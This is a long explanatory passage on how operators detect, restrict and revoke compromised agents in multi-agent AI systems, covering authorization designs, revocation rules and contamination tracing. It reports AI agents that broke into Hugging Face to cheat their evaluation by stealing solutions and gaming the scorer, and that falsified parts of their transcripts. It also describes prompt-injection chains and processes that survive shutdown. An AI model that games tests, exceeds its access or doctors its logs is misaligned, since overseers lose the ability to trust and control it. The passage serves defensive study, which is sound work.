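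Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an investigation that began with only the company's own evidence. An automated system detected the intrusion by connecting several warning signs. Hugging Face then used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of days. It used a model on its own servers, partly because commercial models refused to process the attack data. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the logs from leaving the company, which is a sensible way for any operator to limit the privacy risk of a detailed log.

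At that stage Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and suggests a motive. The investigators believed that the agents were trying to cheat on their test by stealing the solutions. The targets fit this explanation well, since the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to such tests, and an ordinary thief would probably have taken more.

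OpenAI's technical report also concludes that the agents were trying to solve their assigned tasks and had inferred that Hugging Face might host relevant material, including solutions.

METR, an evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, could see much more. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for legitimate solutions. According to METR, they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

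Hugging Face's inference was close, and it correctly inferred that the agents wanted to cheat. But the record of the agents' actions did not establish what they hoped to find, and their reasoning and messages led to a different explanation of that.

Access to the reasoning did not make the evidence complete or fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the AI classifiers used to find these cases missed some. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, but still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

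An operator investigating F would have far less evidence. F steals the bank details by reading the notes and opening one web address, so the theft would be complete before there were enough actions to reveal a pattern.

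## Restricting a suspect branch while its credentials are valid

Suppose a monitor warns the operator at 10:20 that an attacker probably controls A. Nobody has examined F yet, and F's credential is still valid because its key, scope and expiry time haven't changed. An enforcement point that checks only the credential would let F continue. The operator could revoke the credential, but that is drastic when the suspicion is about a different agent.

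*Agent-ZTA* (Asadullah Khan and Toqeer Ali Syed, 2026) offers a milder response, in which an alarm about one agent temporarily restricts what related agents may do but leaves every credential valid. The name refers to zero trust architecture, in which a system checks each request instead of trusting whoever is already inside the network.

### Delegated and usable authority

The model separates two sets of permissions. An agent's delegated authority is the most it may ever do through a given chain of delegations, which is the limit that attenuation sets. Its usable authority is what it may do right now, in light of the latest security reports. Khan and Syed write these as D and E(t), but D and E are already agents in the purchasing example, so here is the central rule in words:

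```
usable authority at time t ⊆ delegated authority
```

An alarm can reduce the authority a suspect branch can use, even to nothing, without changing the authority delegated to it. If the alarm turns out to be false, the operator can restore permissions up to the limit of the original delegation without issuing new credentials.

To find the usable authority, the system takes the overlap of several sets:

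```
usable = delegated
         ∩ operations the branch's current mode allows
         ∩ operations the ordinary rules allow
         ∩ operations allowed given the agent's own condition
         ∩ operations allowed given each relevant ancestor's condition
```

An ancestor is anyone above the agent on its chain. The recorded condition of an agent or ancestor is normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable, where "unavailable" means that the system has no recent, verifiable report. A branch has one of three modes:

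| Mode | What agents on the branch may do, within their delegated authority |
|---|---|
| Normal | Everything, subject to the other checks |
| Restricted | Only the operations on a list in the policy |
| Jail | Only the operations on a list that excludes anything sensitive, and may be empty |

A jailed branch might, for example, be allowed to read approved diagnostic material but not to write, publish to the network or delegate. The term is slightly misleading because jail mode only changes which requests succeed and does not confine the agent's program. If F can reach the internet without passing the enforcement point, the operator also needs a sandbox that blocks that route.

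### What an alarm contains

The model does not detect attacks. An outside monitor has to do that and send an alarm, which Khan and Syed call a security-state event. It has five parts, which for A might be:

```
agent:      A
workflow:   price check (user -> R -> A)
condition:  compromised
observed:   10:20
source:     the operator's monitor
```

The system accepts the alarm only after checking where it came from and how old it is. A policy that the agents cannot alter then determines which agents the alarm affects. These can include the suspect agent, A, and its ancestors and descendants, and the selection can differ for each operation. Selecting an ancestor or descendant does not imply that an attacker controls it too.

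### A request by F after the alarm about A

Suppose that, under the operator's policy, descendants of a compromised agent may read the project notes but may not change them or open web pages. At 10:21, F tries to open another web address. The request goes through six steps:

1. The enforcement point intercepts the call, and a separate decision service confirms F's identity and its chain, user → R → A → F.
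2. The service checks whether F's delegated authority includes opening web pages. It does, so the procedure continues.
3. The service looks up which ancestors matter for this operation. Here, that is A.
4. It reads the latest accepted reports on F, A and the branch. If a required report were missing or out of date, it would deny the request at this point.
5. It applies all the restrictions in the formula. A's condition rules out opening web pages, so it denies the request.
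6. The enforcement point blocks the call. If F tries again, the whole procedure starts afresh.

No language model takes part in the decision, so a persuasive explanation from F would make no difference.

F had already sent the bank details at 10:09. The model cannot reverse completed actions or interrupt those in progress, so here it can only stop F from sending anything more.

E would get the same refusals as F, even though A created E before the attack. The alarm records only when the monitor detected a problem, which may have begun earlier. A policy could treat E more leniently if somebody had established that A was uncompromised at 10:02, but E might since have read something planted in the shared notes. Treating both helpers alike seems reasonable for a short restriction.

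### C's work for B

C has to keep working for B, or the alarm about A will also stop the billing. The system can allow this because it ties each request to the chain of delegations that supports it. When C reads unpaid bills for B, the chain is user → R → B → C. A is not in that chain, so the alarm about A does not affect whether the request is allowed.

| Request after 10:20 | Chain above the agent | Result | Reason |
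|---|---|---|---|
| F opens a web page | user → R → A | Denied | A's condition matters for this operation |
| F reads the project notes | user → R → A | Allowed | The policy permits reading |
| C asks D for a letter, for A | user → R → A | Denied, if the policy also covers letters | A's condition matters for this operation |
| C reads unpaid bills, for B | user → R → B | Allowed | A is not on the chain |
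| B corrects a bill | user → R | Allowed | A is not on the chain |

A cruder rule, under which any agent with a compromised parent had to stop, would have halted C's work for both parents.

The service takes the chain from trusted delegation records because, under the OAuth token exchange standard, services must ignore earlier actors in a token when they decide on access. C also cannot pick its own chain. Khan and Syed state that an agent may not choose another path to escape a restriction, or combine permissions from several paths.

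They assume this can be enforced but do not supply a way to do it. As with the logging gateway, if A's messages have misled C, C could present A's request as work for B. One remedy would be to run a separate copy of C for each delegation, each with only one credential. This would use more resources but keep A's messages out of the context C uses for B's bills.

If a monitor flags C itself, the policy can restrict C on both chains, because it considers C's condition in every decision about C's requests. The last row of the table is more worrying, because a false price from F could still reach the bill through the project notes. The system would miss this because, like the search of A's branch, it follows only delegations.

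### An alarm at D

Alarms can also restrict agents higher up. Now suppose A never read the poisoned page, and C has asked D to write to a supplier about one of B's bills. At 10:30, D's company reports that D read an email containing hidden instructions while working on the letter.

The employer's system accepts the report and attaches it to the workflow that runs from the user through R, B and C to D. The policy puts that workflow in jail mode. At 10:31, D asks C to confirm the supplier's account number, much as Unit 42's malicious research assistant questioned the agent that had delegated work to it. C tries to look up the number for this workflow, and the decision service refuses. If B then tries to correct the bill the letter is about, the service refuses that too.

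Nobody has concluded that B or C is compromised. Khan and Syed describe the parent's workflow as marked for reassessment, meaning the system checks its next requests against the new report. B can continue with unrelated bills as long as the system treats them as a separate workflow.

The model does not specify how to draw that line. The restriction applies to B only if the system recognises that B's correction and D's letter belong to the same branch. Khan and Syed derive the branch from the chain of delegations and the context of the request. But B's chain ends at B and does not include D, so the operator's policy has to link the correction to the letter.

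A restriction can also be too narrow. D writes letters for both A's and B's work, and if it keeps one memory for both, the email may have contaminated both. If the alarm names only B's workflow, C could still send A's letters through D. D's company would have to report both workflows, or the employer would have to assume both are affected.

### Five properties and their assumptions

Khan and Syed state five properties of the system:

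1. An agent's usable authority never exceeds its delegated authority on the chain in question.
2. If a new report on a relevant ancestor rules out an operation, the service denies the next request for it, even if the agent's own credential has not changed.
3. The enforcement point carries out an operation only after approval of that specific request. An earlier approval does not count.
4. If a required report is missing, outdated or unverifiable, the service denies the operation.
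5. If an alarm leads the policy to tighten the restrictions on one branch, it cannot widen permissions there. Permissions on another branch stay the same, as long as the policy has not selected that branch and nothing else has changed.

These follow almost directly from the definitions. The first is true because intersecting sets never adds anything. The fifth protects B's work only if the operator has already written a policy that keeps B's branch separate. An optional safeguard, that a worse report on an ancestor never gives a descendant more permissions, holds only if the operator writes it into the policy.

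The properties also rest on demanding assumptions. The records of identities and delegations must be correct, no attacker may control the policy or the services that apply it, and every protected action must pass the enforcement point. For the system to be useful, the alarms must also be correct, arrive in time and name the right agent. If the monitor never detects that A is compromised, the service will approve every request F makes within its permissions, and all five properties will still hold.

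Khan and Syed report no implementation or measurements. Their evidence is six decisions worked out by hand for a chain of three agents, with outcomes that follow from the policy they chose. They propose comparing the system with one that checks only the agent making the request, giving both the same permissions and measuring how well unaffected branches keep working and the overhead of each decision. They acknowledge that a sufficiently flexible policy engine could use reports on ancestors if someone supplied them. The idea is therefore fairly easy to try with existing software, but nobody yet knows how much harm it would prevent.

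### Missing reports

Denying requests when a report is missing is the safer default for payments, but it interrupts legitimate work. Suppose, for illustration, that each report is available 99% of the time and that failures are independent. A request by F that needs reports on R, A and F would have all three about 97% of the time, and a job with 20 such requests would finish without a refusal only about 55% of the time. In practice, a single outage would probably remove many reports at once, so interruptions would be less frequent but each would affect more agents.

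If every ancestor needs a report, longer chains lead to more refusals. The operator can reduce the number of refusals by requiring reports only for sensitive operations. If the policy treats A as irrelevant to reading notes, a missing report on A won't stop F from reading them.

Accepting older reports would also help, but F could then keep working longer after a lost alarm. If the policy allows reports up to ten minutes old, the last normal report on A is from 10:19, and the alarm at 10:20 gets lost, F could keep opening web pages until 10:29.

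An attacker who can block reports can therefore stop the work if the system denies requests when a report is missing, or keep using the agents undetected if it allows them. Stopping the work is usually less harmful, and the operator can at least tell that something is wrong.

### False alarms as an attack

An attacker may find it easier to provoke an alarm than to block one. The attacker could put a crude injected instruction on a supplier's website, expecting A to ignore it and the monitor to notice it. If the monitor reports A as compromised, the system restricts E, F and C's work for A, although all of them are healthy. The attacker needs no credentials and can repeat this after the operator lifts the restriction.

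The alarm is wrong only about the malicious instruction's effect on A, so checking the alarm's source does not reveal the error. The right monitor sent it, and the instruction it found was malicious.

The harm depends on how much work each alarm stops. Suppose each of the seven agents in the example has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm during a job. If any alarm stops everything, about 6.8% of jobs will stop needlessly. If only alarms about R, B, C or D stop B's work, that work will stop needlessly in about 3.9% of jobs. Restricting one branch at a time therefore reduces needless stops, but it does not help much if the attacker can trigger an alarm about R, which is an ancestor of every other agent, or about D, which reads mail from outsiders.

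Khan and Syed warn that rules that are too broad can block legitimate work, while narrow ones can miss important dependencies. A sensible policy would let a single uncertain alarm block only actions that are hard to undo, such as sending payments or letters, and would require independent evidence before restricting a whole branch. Attackers could still cause delays, but they would find it harder to stop all the work with one malicious web page.

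### Signals between organisations

The warning about D has to come from another company. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes a 2025 breach that illustrates the problem. Attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. From 8 to 17 August, they copied data from more than 700 organisations, each of which checked Drift's tokens on its own. Drift revoked its credentials on 20 August, but Cloudflare, one of the victims, did not hear until 23 August.

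Kolhe, who works for the identity company Okta, concludes that a revocation in one organisation should reach all the others at once. But the attackers had already taken the data by 20 August. A faster message would have given Cloudflare three more days to replace the 104 exposed API tokens, but preventing the theft would have required earlier detection.

Kolhe also attributes the delay to a missing protocol, but this was no longer accurate when the article appeared in March 2026. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, had approved three specifications for sharing security events in September 2025. The basic one is the Shared Signals Framework. According to the foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page, events travel between organisations in streams, and each event is a separate token that identifies its subject.

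A second specification defines what the events can mean. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, set out eight types, including the revocation of a session and a change in a credential. The most useful for a temporary restriction is a change in risk level, which D's company could send without revoking anything. Its fields correspond only partly to the alarm in Agent-ZTA:

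| Part of an Agent-ZTA alarm | Closest field in a risk-level event |
|---|---|
| Agent | The subject's identifier and the type of subject |
| Workflow | No dedicated field |
| Condition | Low, medium or high risk |
| Time observed | The time of the change |
| Source | The issuer |

The specification covers "human or robotic users", so D can be the subject. Its named subject types include users, devices, sessions and groups, and organisations can use other types that the framework defines, but it has no standard way to identify a chain of delegations. The employer could therefore learn that D is at high risk without learning whether the problem concerns A's letters, B's letters or both. The two companies could work around this by opening a separate session with D for each delegation and reporting on each session.

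The working group has recognised that agents may need more than this. At a September 2025 meeting (Tulshibagwale, 2025, *Call notes*), George Fletcher of Practical Identity asked how to revoke an agent's session, what should trigger this, and what harm it might do. He thought the group might need to define new events for agents. Mike Kiser of SailPoint wanted records to show on whose behalf an agent had worked. A February 2026 agenda (OpenID Foundation, 2026, *WG Meeting*) included a related problem. Revocation events focus on one user, and a conference audience had asked how to sign out a whole organisation. An operator who wants to restrict a whole branch has much the same problem.

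*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies the existing events to agents. This draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, lets any agent, tool or service subscribe to them. A recipient should respond to a relevant event by reducing access, for example by ending sessions, discarding stored tokens or rechecking its policy. It must not keep using a stored token or decision that is no longer valid. Logs must record the risk information behind each decision and the cause of any revocation.

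Kasselman and colleagues wanted to reuse the OpenID specifications instead of inventing new ones, according to minutes of a June 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026). By September, an IETF working group had adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. The July text calls for enforcement "without undue delay" but sets no deadline, and it does not specify which descendants a signal should affect. A deployer could follow it and still need a policy like Agent-ZTA's to decide how an alarm about D should affect B.

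Products from different companies also have to interpret the events alike. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for this, with use cases for revoked sessions, changed credentials and devices that no longer comply with policy, but not for changes in risk level. The profile is not final. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), the group decided in September to revise it and restart the review.

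False alarms are harder to handle when they come from outside. According to the OpenID Foundation, an earlier draft of the Shared Signals Framework addressed the risk that an attacker might insert a subject into an event stream. It also addressed the risk that one incident might set off a chain of further events, and added a shared transaction identifier so that recipients could recognise events with the same cause. Such chains are a particular risk if alarms travel both up and down a delegation graph.

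Even with those measures, the employer does not know how far to trust D's company. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) reports that most agent deployments still depend on makeshift arrangements, such as manually managed access lists and unsigned credentials. The employer could limit the damage from a false report by accepting reports from D's company only about D, and by blocking only work that depends on D in response. A true report might still arrive late, because D's company would have to detect the problem and then admit it to a customer.

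## Choosing which descendants lose authority

Suppose the operator now examines A's context, finds the planted instruction and decides to revoke A's authority permanently. E, F, C and D all hold some authority that came through A, so the operator also has to decide which of them lose it.

### The subtree rule

The simplest option is to remove authority from all four descendants. In *InterSAGE*, revoking an agent's credential revokes every descendant's credential in the same step. A service that checks F's credential follows the chain up towards the registry, finds that A's credential has been revoked and rejects F.

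*L3M* removes the agents themselves. Retiring an agent deletes its working directory and its record of permissions, so nothing can run under its name again. The system also retires the agent's descendants, deepest first, and returns any borrowed computing budget to the lender. It keeps the logs, which an investigator will want to read.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, apply the same rule to agents that rewrite their own code and start new versions of themselves. If an operator revokes an ancestor, every dependent descendant fails its next permission check, even if it was offline at the time. It can continue only with new authority from a source outside the revoked line.

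The subtree rule is exact if every agent has one parent, because losing that parent removes the agent's only route back to the user. All three designs assume single parents. In L3M, for example, an agent's name contains its parent's name, like a folder path, so no agent can have two parents. InterSAGE also keeps each delegation chain within one customer organisation, so C could not delegate to D.

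C has two parents, though, so a cascade from A would also end the work that C and D do for B.

### How databases handled shared permissions

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a solution to the same problem in System R, a database then under development at IBM. The creator of a table could grant other users the right to read or change it, and could let them pass that right on.

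System R defines revocation so that permissions should end up as if the revoked grant had never been made. A user with no other source for the right loses it, as does everyone who got it only from that user, but a user with an independent source keeps it. To check for an independent source, the system could trace every chain of grants back to the table's creator and see whether any chain avoids the person who is revoking.

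Letting users keep a right whenever they hold another grant of it fails when grants form a circle. If Ann grants a right to Dora, Dora grants it to Yusuf, and Yusuf grants it back to Dora, then Dora still holds Yusuf's grant after Ann revokes hers, even though Yusuf's grant derives from Dora's own.

System R solved this by storing the time of each grant. A right that Dora received after passing it on to Yusuf can't be what entitled her to pass it on. Here is an example from the 1976 paper, with names in place of letters:

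| Time | From | To | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Ann | Dora | Read, insert |
| 20 | Ben | Dora | Read, delete |
| 25 | Dora | Yusuf | Read, insert, delete |
| 30 | Carl | Dora | Read, delete |

At time 35, Ben revokes his grant. Dora can still delete because Carl also granted her that right, but he did so after she had passed it to Yusuf. Yusuf therefore loses the right to delete. He keeps the rights to read and insert, which Ann's earlier grant supports.

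The original scheme stored only the earliest of several identical grants between the same two people. Suppose Ann grants a right to Dora at time 10, gains a second source of the right at time 20, and repeats the grant to Dora at time 30. If Ann then loses her first source, the grant from time 10 should be revoked, but the one from time 30 should remain valid. Because the original scheme never stored the second grant, it would wrongly remove Dora's right. A correction in 1978 allowed the system to store several grants between the same pair.

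Agent systems need the same kind of history. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export when the organisation revokes the grant it gave the agent's manager. The export must stop if the agent's authority came only through the manager, but it can go ahead if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. Before the revocation, both cases have the same permissions and the same list of who can reach whom through delegations, so the system can tell them apart only if it has kept a record of the direct grants.

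Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. With seven agents below one user, as in the purchasing example, a single pattern of who can reach whom can correspond to at least 2²¹ (about two million) situations that call for different decisions later.

They also tested whether language models could keep track of grants. GPT-5.6 judged both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history, but in none when it had a short summary, because the two summaries in each pair were identical. In a separate test, the open-weight models Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 got 94 and 88 of 96 pairs right with an exact list of grants, but only 57 and 61 when they had to maintain their own notes as the grants changed. An operator should therefore keep the list in ordinary software and not rely on an agent's memory of it.

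### VERA's rule for agents

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applies the idea of independent sources to agents that may belong to different companies. Liu and Yu also designed the co-signed ancestry records. In VERA, each revocation cancels one delegation instead of an agent or a credential. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unrevoked route connects it to the user, who is the trusted starting point.

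Let G be the delegation graph, e the delegation to withdraw, and reach(G) the set of agents that the user can reach by following the arrows. The agents that should lose authority are:

```
T(e) = reach(G) minus reach(G without e)
```

In words, these are the agents that had a route before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. They are also exactly the agents whose every route used e, which takes two steps to prove:

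- Take any agent in T(e). It had a route before and has none now. If one of its routes had avoided e, that route would still exist, so all of them must have used e.
- Now take any agent that had a route and whose every route used e. Removing e breaks all of its routes, so the agent is in T(e).

The software can find this set by searching the graph twice, once with e and once without it.

If the operator withdraws the delegation from A to C, the user can still reach C through R and B, and D through C, so no agent should lose authority. A tree cascade, which removes the child and everything below it, would remove both C and D. The next table compares VERA's rule with a tree cascade and with a cascade that stops at the employer's own systems.

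| Delegation withdrawn | Should lose authority | Tree cascade removes | Employer-only cascade removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → C | Nobody | C, D | C |
| R → A | A, E, F | A, C, D, E, F | A, C, E, F |
| A → C and B → C together | C, D | C, D | C |

An operator who has just found the planted instruction in A would choose the second row. VERA's rule removes A and its two helpers but leaves the billing work intact.

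The third row shows the opposite failure. With both of C's parents gone, nobody authorises D any more. But D belongs to another company, and the employer's cascade does not extend to that company's systems, so D could go on writing to suppliers. Liu and colleagues argue that revocation usually works this way today, because each company or service administers only its own credentials.

In the same row, withdrawing either A → C or B → C alone cuts off nobody. If the system works out each result from the original graph and then combines the two lists, it will conclude that C and D keep their authority, even though neither has a route left. The system can avoid this mistake by deleting the first delegation before working out the effect of withdrawing the second. The risk is greatest when separate servers handle revocations at the same time, which could easily happen during an incident. VERA therefore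 accepts several delegations in one request and computes the combined effect of revoking them.

### Whose work is C doing?

VERA's rule treats C's parents as alternatives, so either one is enough for C to keep its authority. If company policy required both A and B to approve a change to a supplier's account, losing A should stop that change. Liu and colleagues say such policies need a different rule.

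Even when one parent is enough for C to keep its authority, revoking A may not stop the work that came from A. C delegates to D twice, once for A's letters and once for B's, but VERA's graph has a single arrow from C to D, which survives because B still supports it. Unless something else separates the two jobs, D could carry on with A's letters after the operator has revoked A.

Griffiths and Wade also addressed this problem by letting users attach a label to a grant. Revoking the grant would remove everything the recipient had passed on under that label, even if the recipient still held the same right from someone else. If C had labelled its first delegation to D as A's work, revoking A would end that delegation and leave B's alone.

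Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, raise a similar objection. Removing a shared worker stops valid work, but keeping it unchanged could let it continue to use the revoked authority while appearing to act under the other parent's. In their design, each piece of work has a record of the source of authority it relies on. After a revocation, the work may continue only if the system explicitly moves it to a source that is sufficient without the revoked one. B's letters could continue under this rule, but A's could continue only if B's authority also covered them, which depends on how precisely the delegations describe the work.

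This makes the logging gateway's records useful again, because they already distinguish C's delegation to D for A from its delegation to D for B, provided that C identified each job honestly.

### Proving the result to another company

D's company has no reason to take the employer's word for who has lost authority. VERA lets it check the result without asking a central service, using three kinds of signed evidence:

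- For each agent that keeps its authority, one complete route from a trusted starting point, with no revoked delegations on it.
- For each agent that loses authority, the full list of delegations to it that its deployer has accepted. Any that remain unrevoked must come from other agents that are losing authority too.
- A roster of all the agents that had authority before, so that nobody can leave one out.

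Without the full list, someone could make C look cut off by showing D's company A's delegation to C and hiding B's. C's deployer has signed a list that contains both, so the omission would be obvious. Liu and colleagues tried this attack 40 times, and the software rejected every attempt.

Finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds in a graph of 2,000 agents. Checking the evidence took longer, about 46 milliseconds for 200 agents and 464 milliseconds for 2,000, mostly because of the signatures. The recipient does this work when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call.

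The scheme assumes that deployers don't sign contradictory evidence. It also gives an exact answer only for the revocations the recipient has seen, so D's company may act on an outdated list until the revocation message arrives.

### Tests with agent frameworks

The main test used LangGraph, a popular framework for building agent workflows. Liu and colleagues ran seven fixed workflows and 18 versions of a customer-support workflow 20 times each, for 500 runs in total. They reconstructed 2,000 signed delegations from the calls between agents. Thirteen of the 25 workflow versions had an agent with several parents, and eight had agents shared across deployers.

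They then withdrew 1,960 delegations, one at a time, and compared which agents each rule removed. A tree cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and a cascade limited to one deployer did so in 49%. In 320 selected cases where a shared agent had another parent, VERA's rule kept the agent every time and the tree cascade removed it every time. The deployer-limited cascade missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where an agent at another deployer should have been removed.

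VERA's perfect score is not very informative, because VERA's rule defines the right answer. The failure rates of the other rules are more informative, but they are based on less data than the totals suggest. The 20 repeats of each workflow version were deterministic, so the 1,960 withdrawals probably include only about 98 distinct ones, and the 320 shared-agent cases only 16. Liu and colleagues rightly treat the 25 versions as the sample when they estimate frequencies. On that basis, the tree cascade removed too many agents for 46.9% of delegations on average (95% confidence interval 29.3% to 64.8%).

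The workflows were also the researchers' own test cases, so to see what other developers build, they extracted 47 workflow graphs from the code of 28 third-party LangGraph applications. In 31 of the graphs, at least one step had several parents. The tree cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the arrows in the 18 graphs without loops, the only ones suitable for the test. This is good evidence that shared steps are common, but it is weaker evidence about authority, because an arrow in a program may mean only that one step follows another.

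A smaller test covered A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, and the frameworks AutoGen and CrewAI. It produced nine traces with 53 delegations, all of which fitted VERA's format and passed its signature checks. This suggests developers could add VERA to existing frameworks without rewriting them. The test doesn't show how often users of those frameworks share agents.

### Synthetic stress tests

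The remaining experiments used computer-generated graphs. In one set, with graphs of 100 to 2,000 agents, the tree cascade removed too many agents in every sampled revocation. The average number removed by mistake ranged from 5.9 in small, sparse graphs to 79.7 in large, dense ones. Each new agent in these graphs is attached to two or four existing ones, so a high error rate was almost inevitable.

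In another 200 random graphs, the researchers tried five ways of choosing which delegation to withdraw. The tree cascade removed too much in 63.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the method.

Liu and colleagues also tested simultaneous revocations on random graphs. They withdrew two to four of the delegations to agents with several parents, then compared the result of withdrawing them jointly with the combined results of withdrawing each separately. In about 21% of 39,991 trials, the separate calculations missed at least one agent that the joint calculation found. They missed an average of 0.24 agents per trial and at most five. Liu and colleagues present this as a rare but real programming error, not as an estimate of how often it would occur in practice.

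### Authority and contamination follow different paths

Under VERA's rule, C keeps its authority because B still authorises it, which is correct as far as permission is concerned. But A may have sent C the planted instruction after 10:05, and withdrawing A's delegation would not remove it from C's context. Griffiths and Wade noted a similar limit in 1976, writing that their scheme did not stop authorised users from copying data to other people.

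The revocation papers do not test this problem, so applying it to the purchasing example means inferring from their definitions. After a compromise, the operator needs one list of agents that have lost every valid route to the user and a separate list of agents to inspect because A could have influenced them since 10:05.

Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe software that could help to produce the second list. It records authority as a tree and the movement of data as a separate graph. Once an alert identifies a faulty output or agent, the software marks it as tainted and follows the data forwards:

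```
v is tainted if v is the original source, or
v used something from u at or after the time u became tainted
```

The timing condition keeps the list from growing needlessly. If C used A's results at 10:04, before A read the poisoned page, that exchange does not taint C.

A smart-home experiment by Zhan and colleagues shows why withdrawing the source's authority can come too late. A planning agent gave a home assistant a schedule with one corrupted entry. The assistant answered users' requests and controlled a desk lamp, while an independent agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The researchers then compared several responses to an alert.

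When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, blocking the planner's output was enough, and all 45 answers were correct. When it came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, blocking the planner still let through 13 lamp commands based on the bad schedule, as many as when the researchers did nothing. Tracing the bad data and pausing everything it had tainted stopped all 13, and the independent agent completed all ten of its commands. The assistant gave no correct answers after the late alert under any of the responses, so pausing it did little harm.

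In the purchasing example, the same method would start with A at 10:05. F becomes tainted when it receives its task at 10:07, C when it uses its first message from A after 10:05, and D when it acts on C's request at 10:10. C made its 10:11 request to D on B's behalf, but by then C's context may have contained A's text, so that letter is suspect too. Separate delegation identifiers don't help if C uses one memory for both jobs.

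| Agent | Does it lose authority if the operator withdraws R → A? | Could A have influenced it since 10:05? | What changes if nobody knows when A was compromised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Yes | Only through later messages or files, such as the project notes | Its original task and context are suspect too |
| F | Yes | Yes, from its creation at 10:07 | Nothing |
| C | No, because B still authorises it | Yes, if it used a message from A after 10:05 | Everything it received from A since 10:03 is suspect, and so is the scope A chose |
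| D | No, because C still has authority through B | Yes, through C's requests | Earlier requests from C are suspect too |

F is on both lists. E loses its authority even though it may not be compromised. C and D may be following an attacker's instruction but keep their authority, so an operator who inspected only the agents that VERA removes would miss them.

*An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) proposed a second, non-cascading kind of revocation, which withdraws a user's right without automatically withdrawing what that user has granted to others. An agent system with this option could remove A and leave E working. The operator would then have to revoke F separately and still check what E had read.

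The list of agents to inspect can extend beyond A's descendants. B belongs on the list if it used a false price from the project notes or a reply from C after C became tainted. R belongs on it if A has reported any results since 10:05, and R's later instructions could then affect all the other agents. In the worst case, the operator would have to inspect all seven agents, but temporarily restricting them during the inspection may be enough, without revoking them all.

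### How far to follow the data

Airlock treats everything an agent received as used unless the agent's software declares otherwise. This cautious rule can make the list very long, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that distrusting all derived content could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

The list need not include everything, at least in systems where agents share little. In the smart-home test, 15 of 81 tasks were tainted when the late alert came. Across seven other workflows, a median of five tasks were tainted, about half the number the fault would eventually have reached.

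Searching contexts for the planted words is a poor way to shorten the list. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), agents summarised toxic conversations and passed the summaries to other agents. A classifier rated all the summaries as clean, but agents that read them produced messages with an average toxicity of 0.141, compared with 0.001 after neutral summaries. Toxic language differs from a planted instruction, but the result suggests that C could carry A's influence without containing any sentence from the poisoned page. C's context may therefore need cleaning even if a search finds nothing.

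### When the time of compromise is unknown

The operator can start from 10:05 only if they know which page was poisoned. Often they will have only the alarm at 10:20. Starting from the alarm would be a serious mistake, because A's creation of F at 10:07 and F's sending of the bank details at 10:09 would both look safe.

Picking too early a time means inspecting some healthy agents, but picking one too late may miss a compromised agent. A sensible starting point is therefore the last moment when somebody can show that A was sound. If nobody has checked A since it started, the operator has to go back to its start, which puts both E's creation at 10:02 and the delegation to C at 10:03 under suspicion.

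Under VERA's rule, the same descendants lose authority whether A was compromised at 10:01 or 10:05, because the rule depends only on which delegations the operator withdraws. But the operator may now want to withdraw more delegations.

Sometimes the source is unknown as well. If the first sign of trouble is a strange letter from D, Airlock can trace the data backwards to a short list of possible sources, then forwards from those. The backward search might lead to A or to an email that D read on its own.

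The compromise may have begun even before A started. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agents pick up a hidden rule from a shared memory or an add-on. The agents behave normally for months, until an ordinary-looking email triggers the rule. Deleting the email would leave the rule in place. If A had loaded such a memory when it started, the operator would have to find out who wrote it and which other agents had loaded it, including agents never connected to A's branch.

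## Making a suspension take effect

At 10:20 the operator decides to suspend A and its helpers, and ends A's process. A's model can no longer plan anything, but F keeps running because it is a separate program with its own credential. Any job that A's branch has already handed to another service also keeps running.

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls F a zombie agent if services still accept its credential after F's parent has lost authority. In one example, a coding assistant creates 50 helpers to patch a company's software, then starts producing patches with security flaws. The operator shuts the assistant down, but each helper holds a token valid for an hour and keeps deploying faulty code. Reid and colleagues recommend that a signal to stop a supervising agent also reach the agents below it.

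Some work needs no further token. According to *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), an agent may have scheduled a future action before it stopped, or launched a program that runs independently. Stopping the agent can also trigger a new task, because a program could be set to start one when a regular signal from the agent ceases. The paper recommends that the system record everything agents start, keep those records out of the agents' reach, and disable any such trigger before stopping the agent. This works only for recorded triggers, and a script that A launched from a command line might have set one up without leaving a record.

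### Processes that survive a stop command

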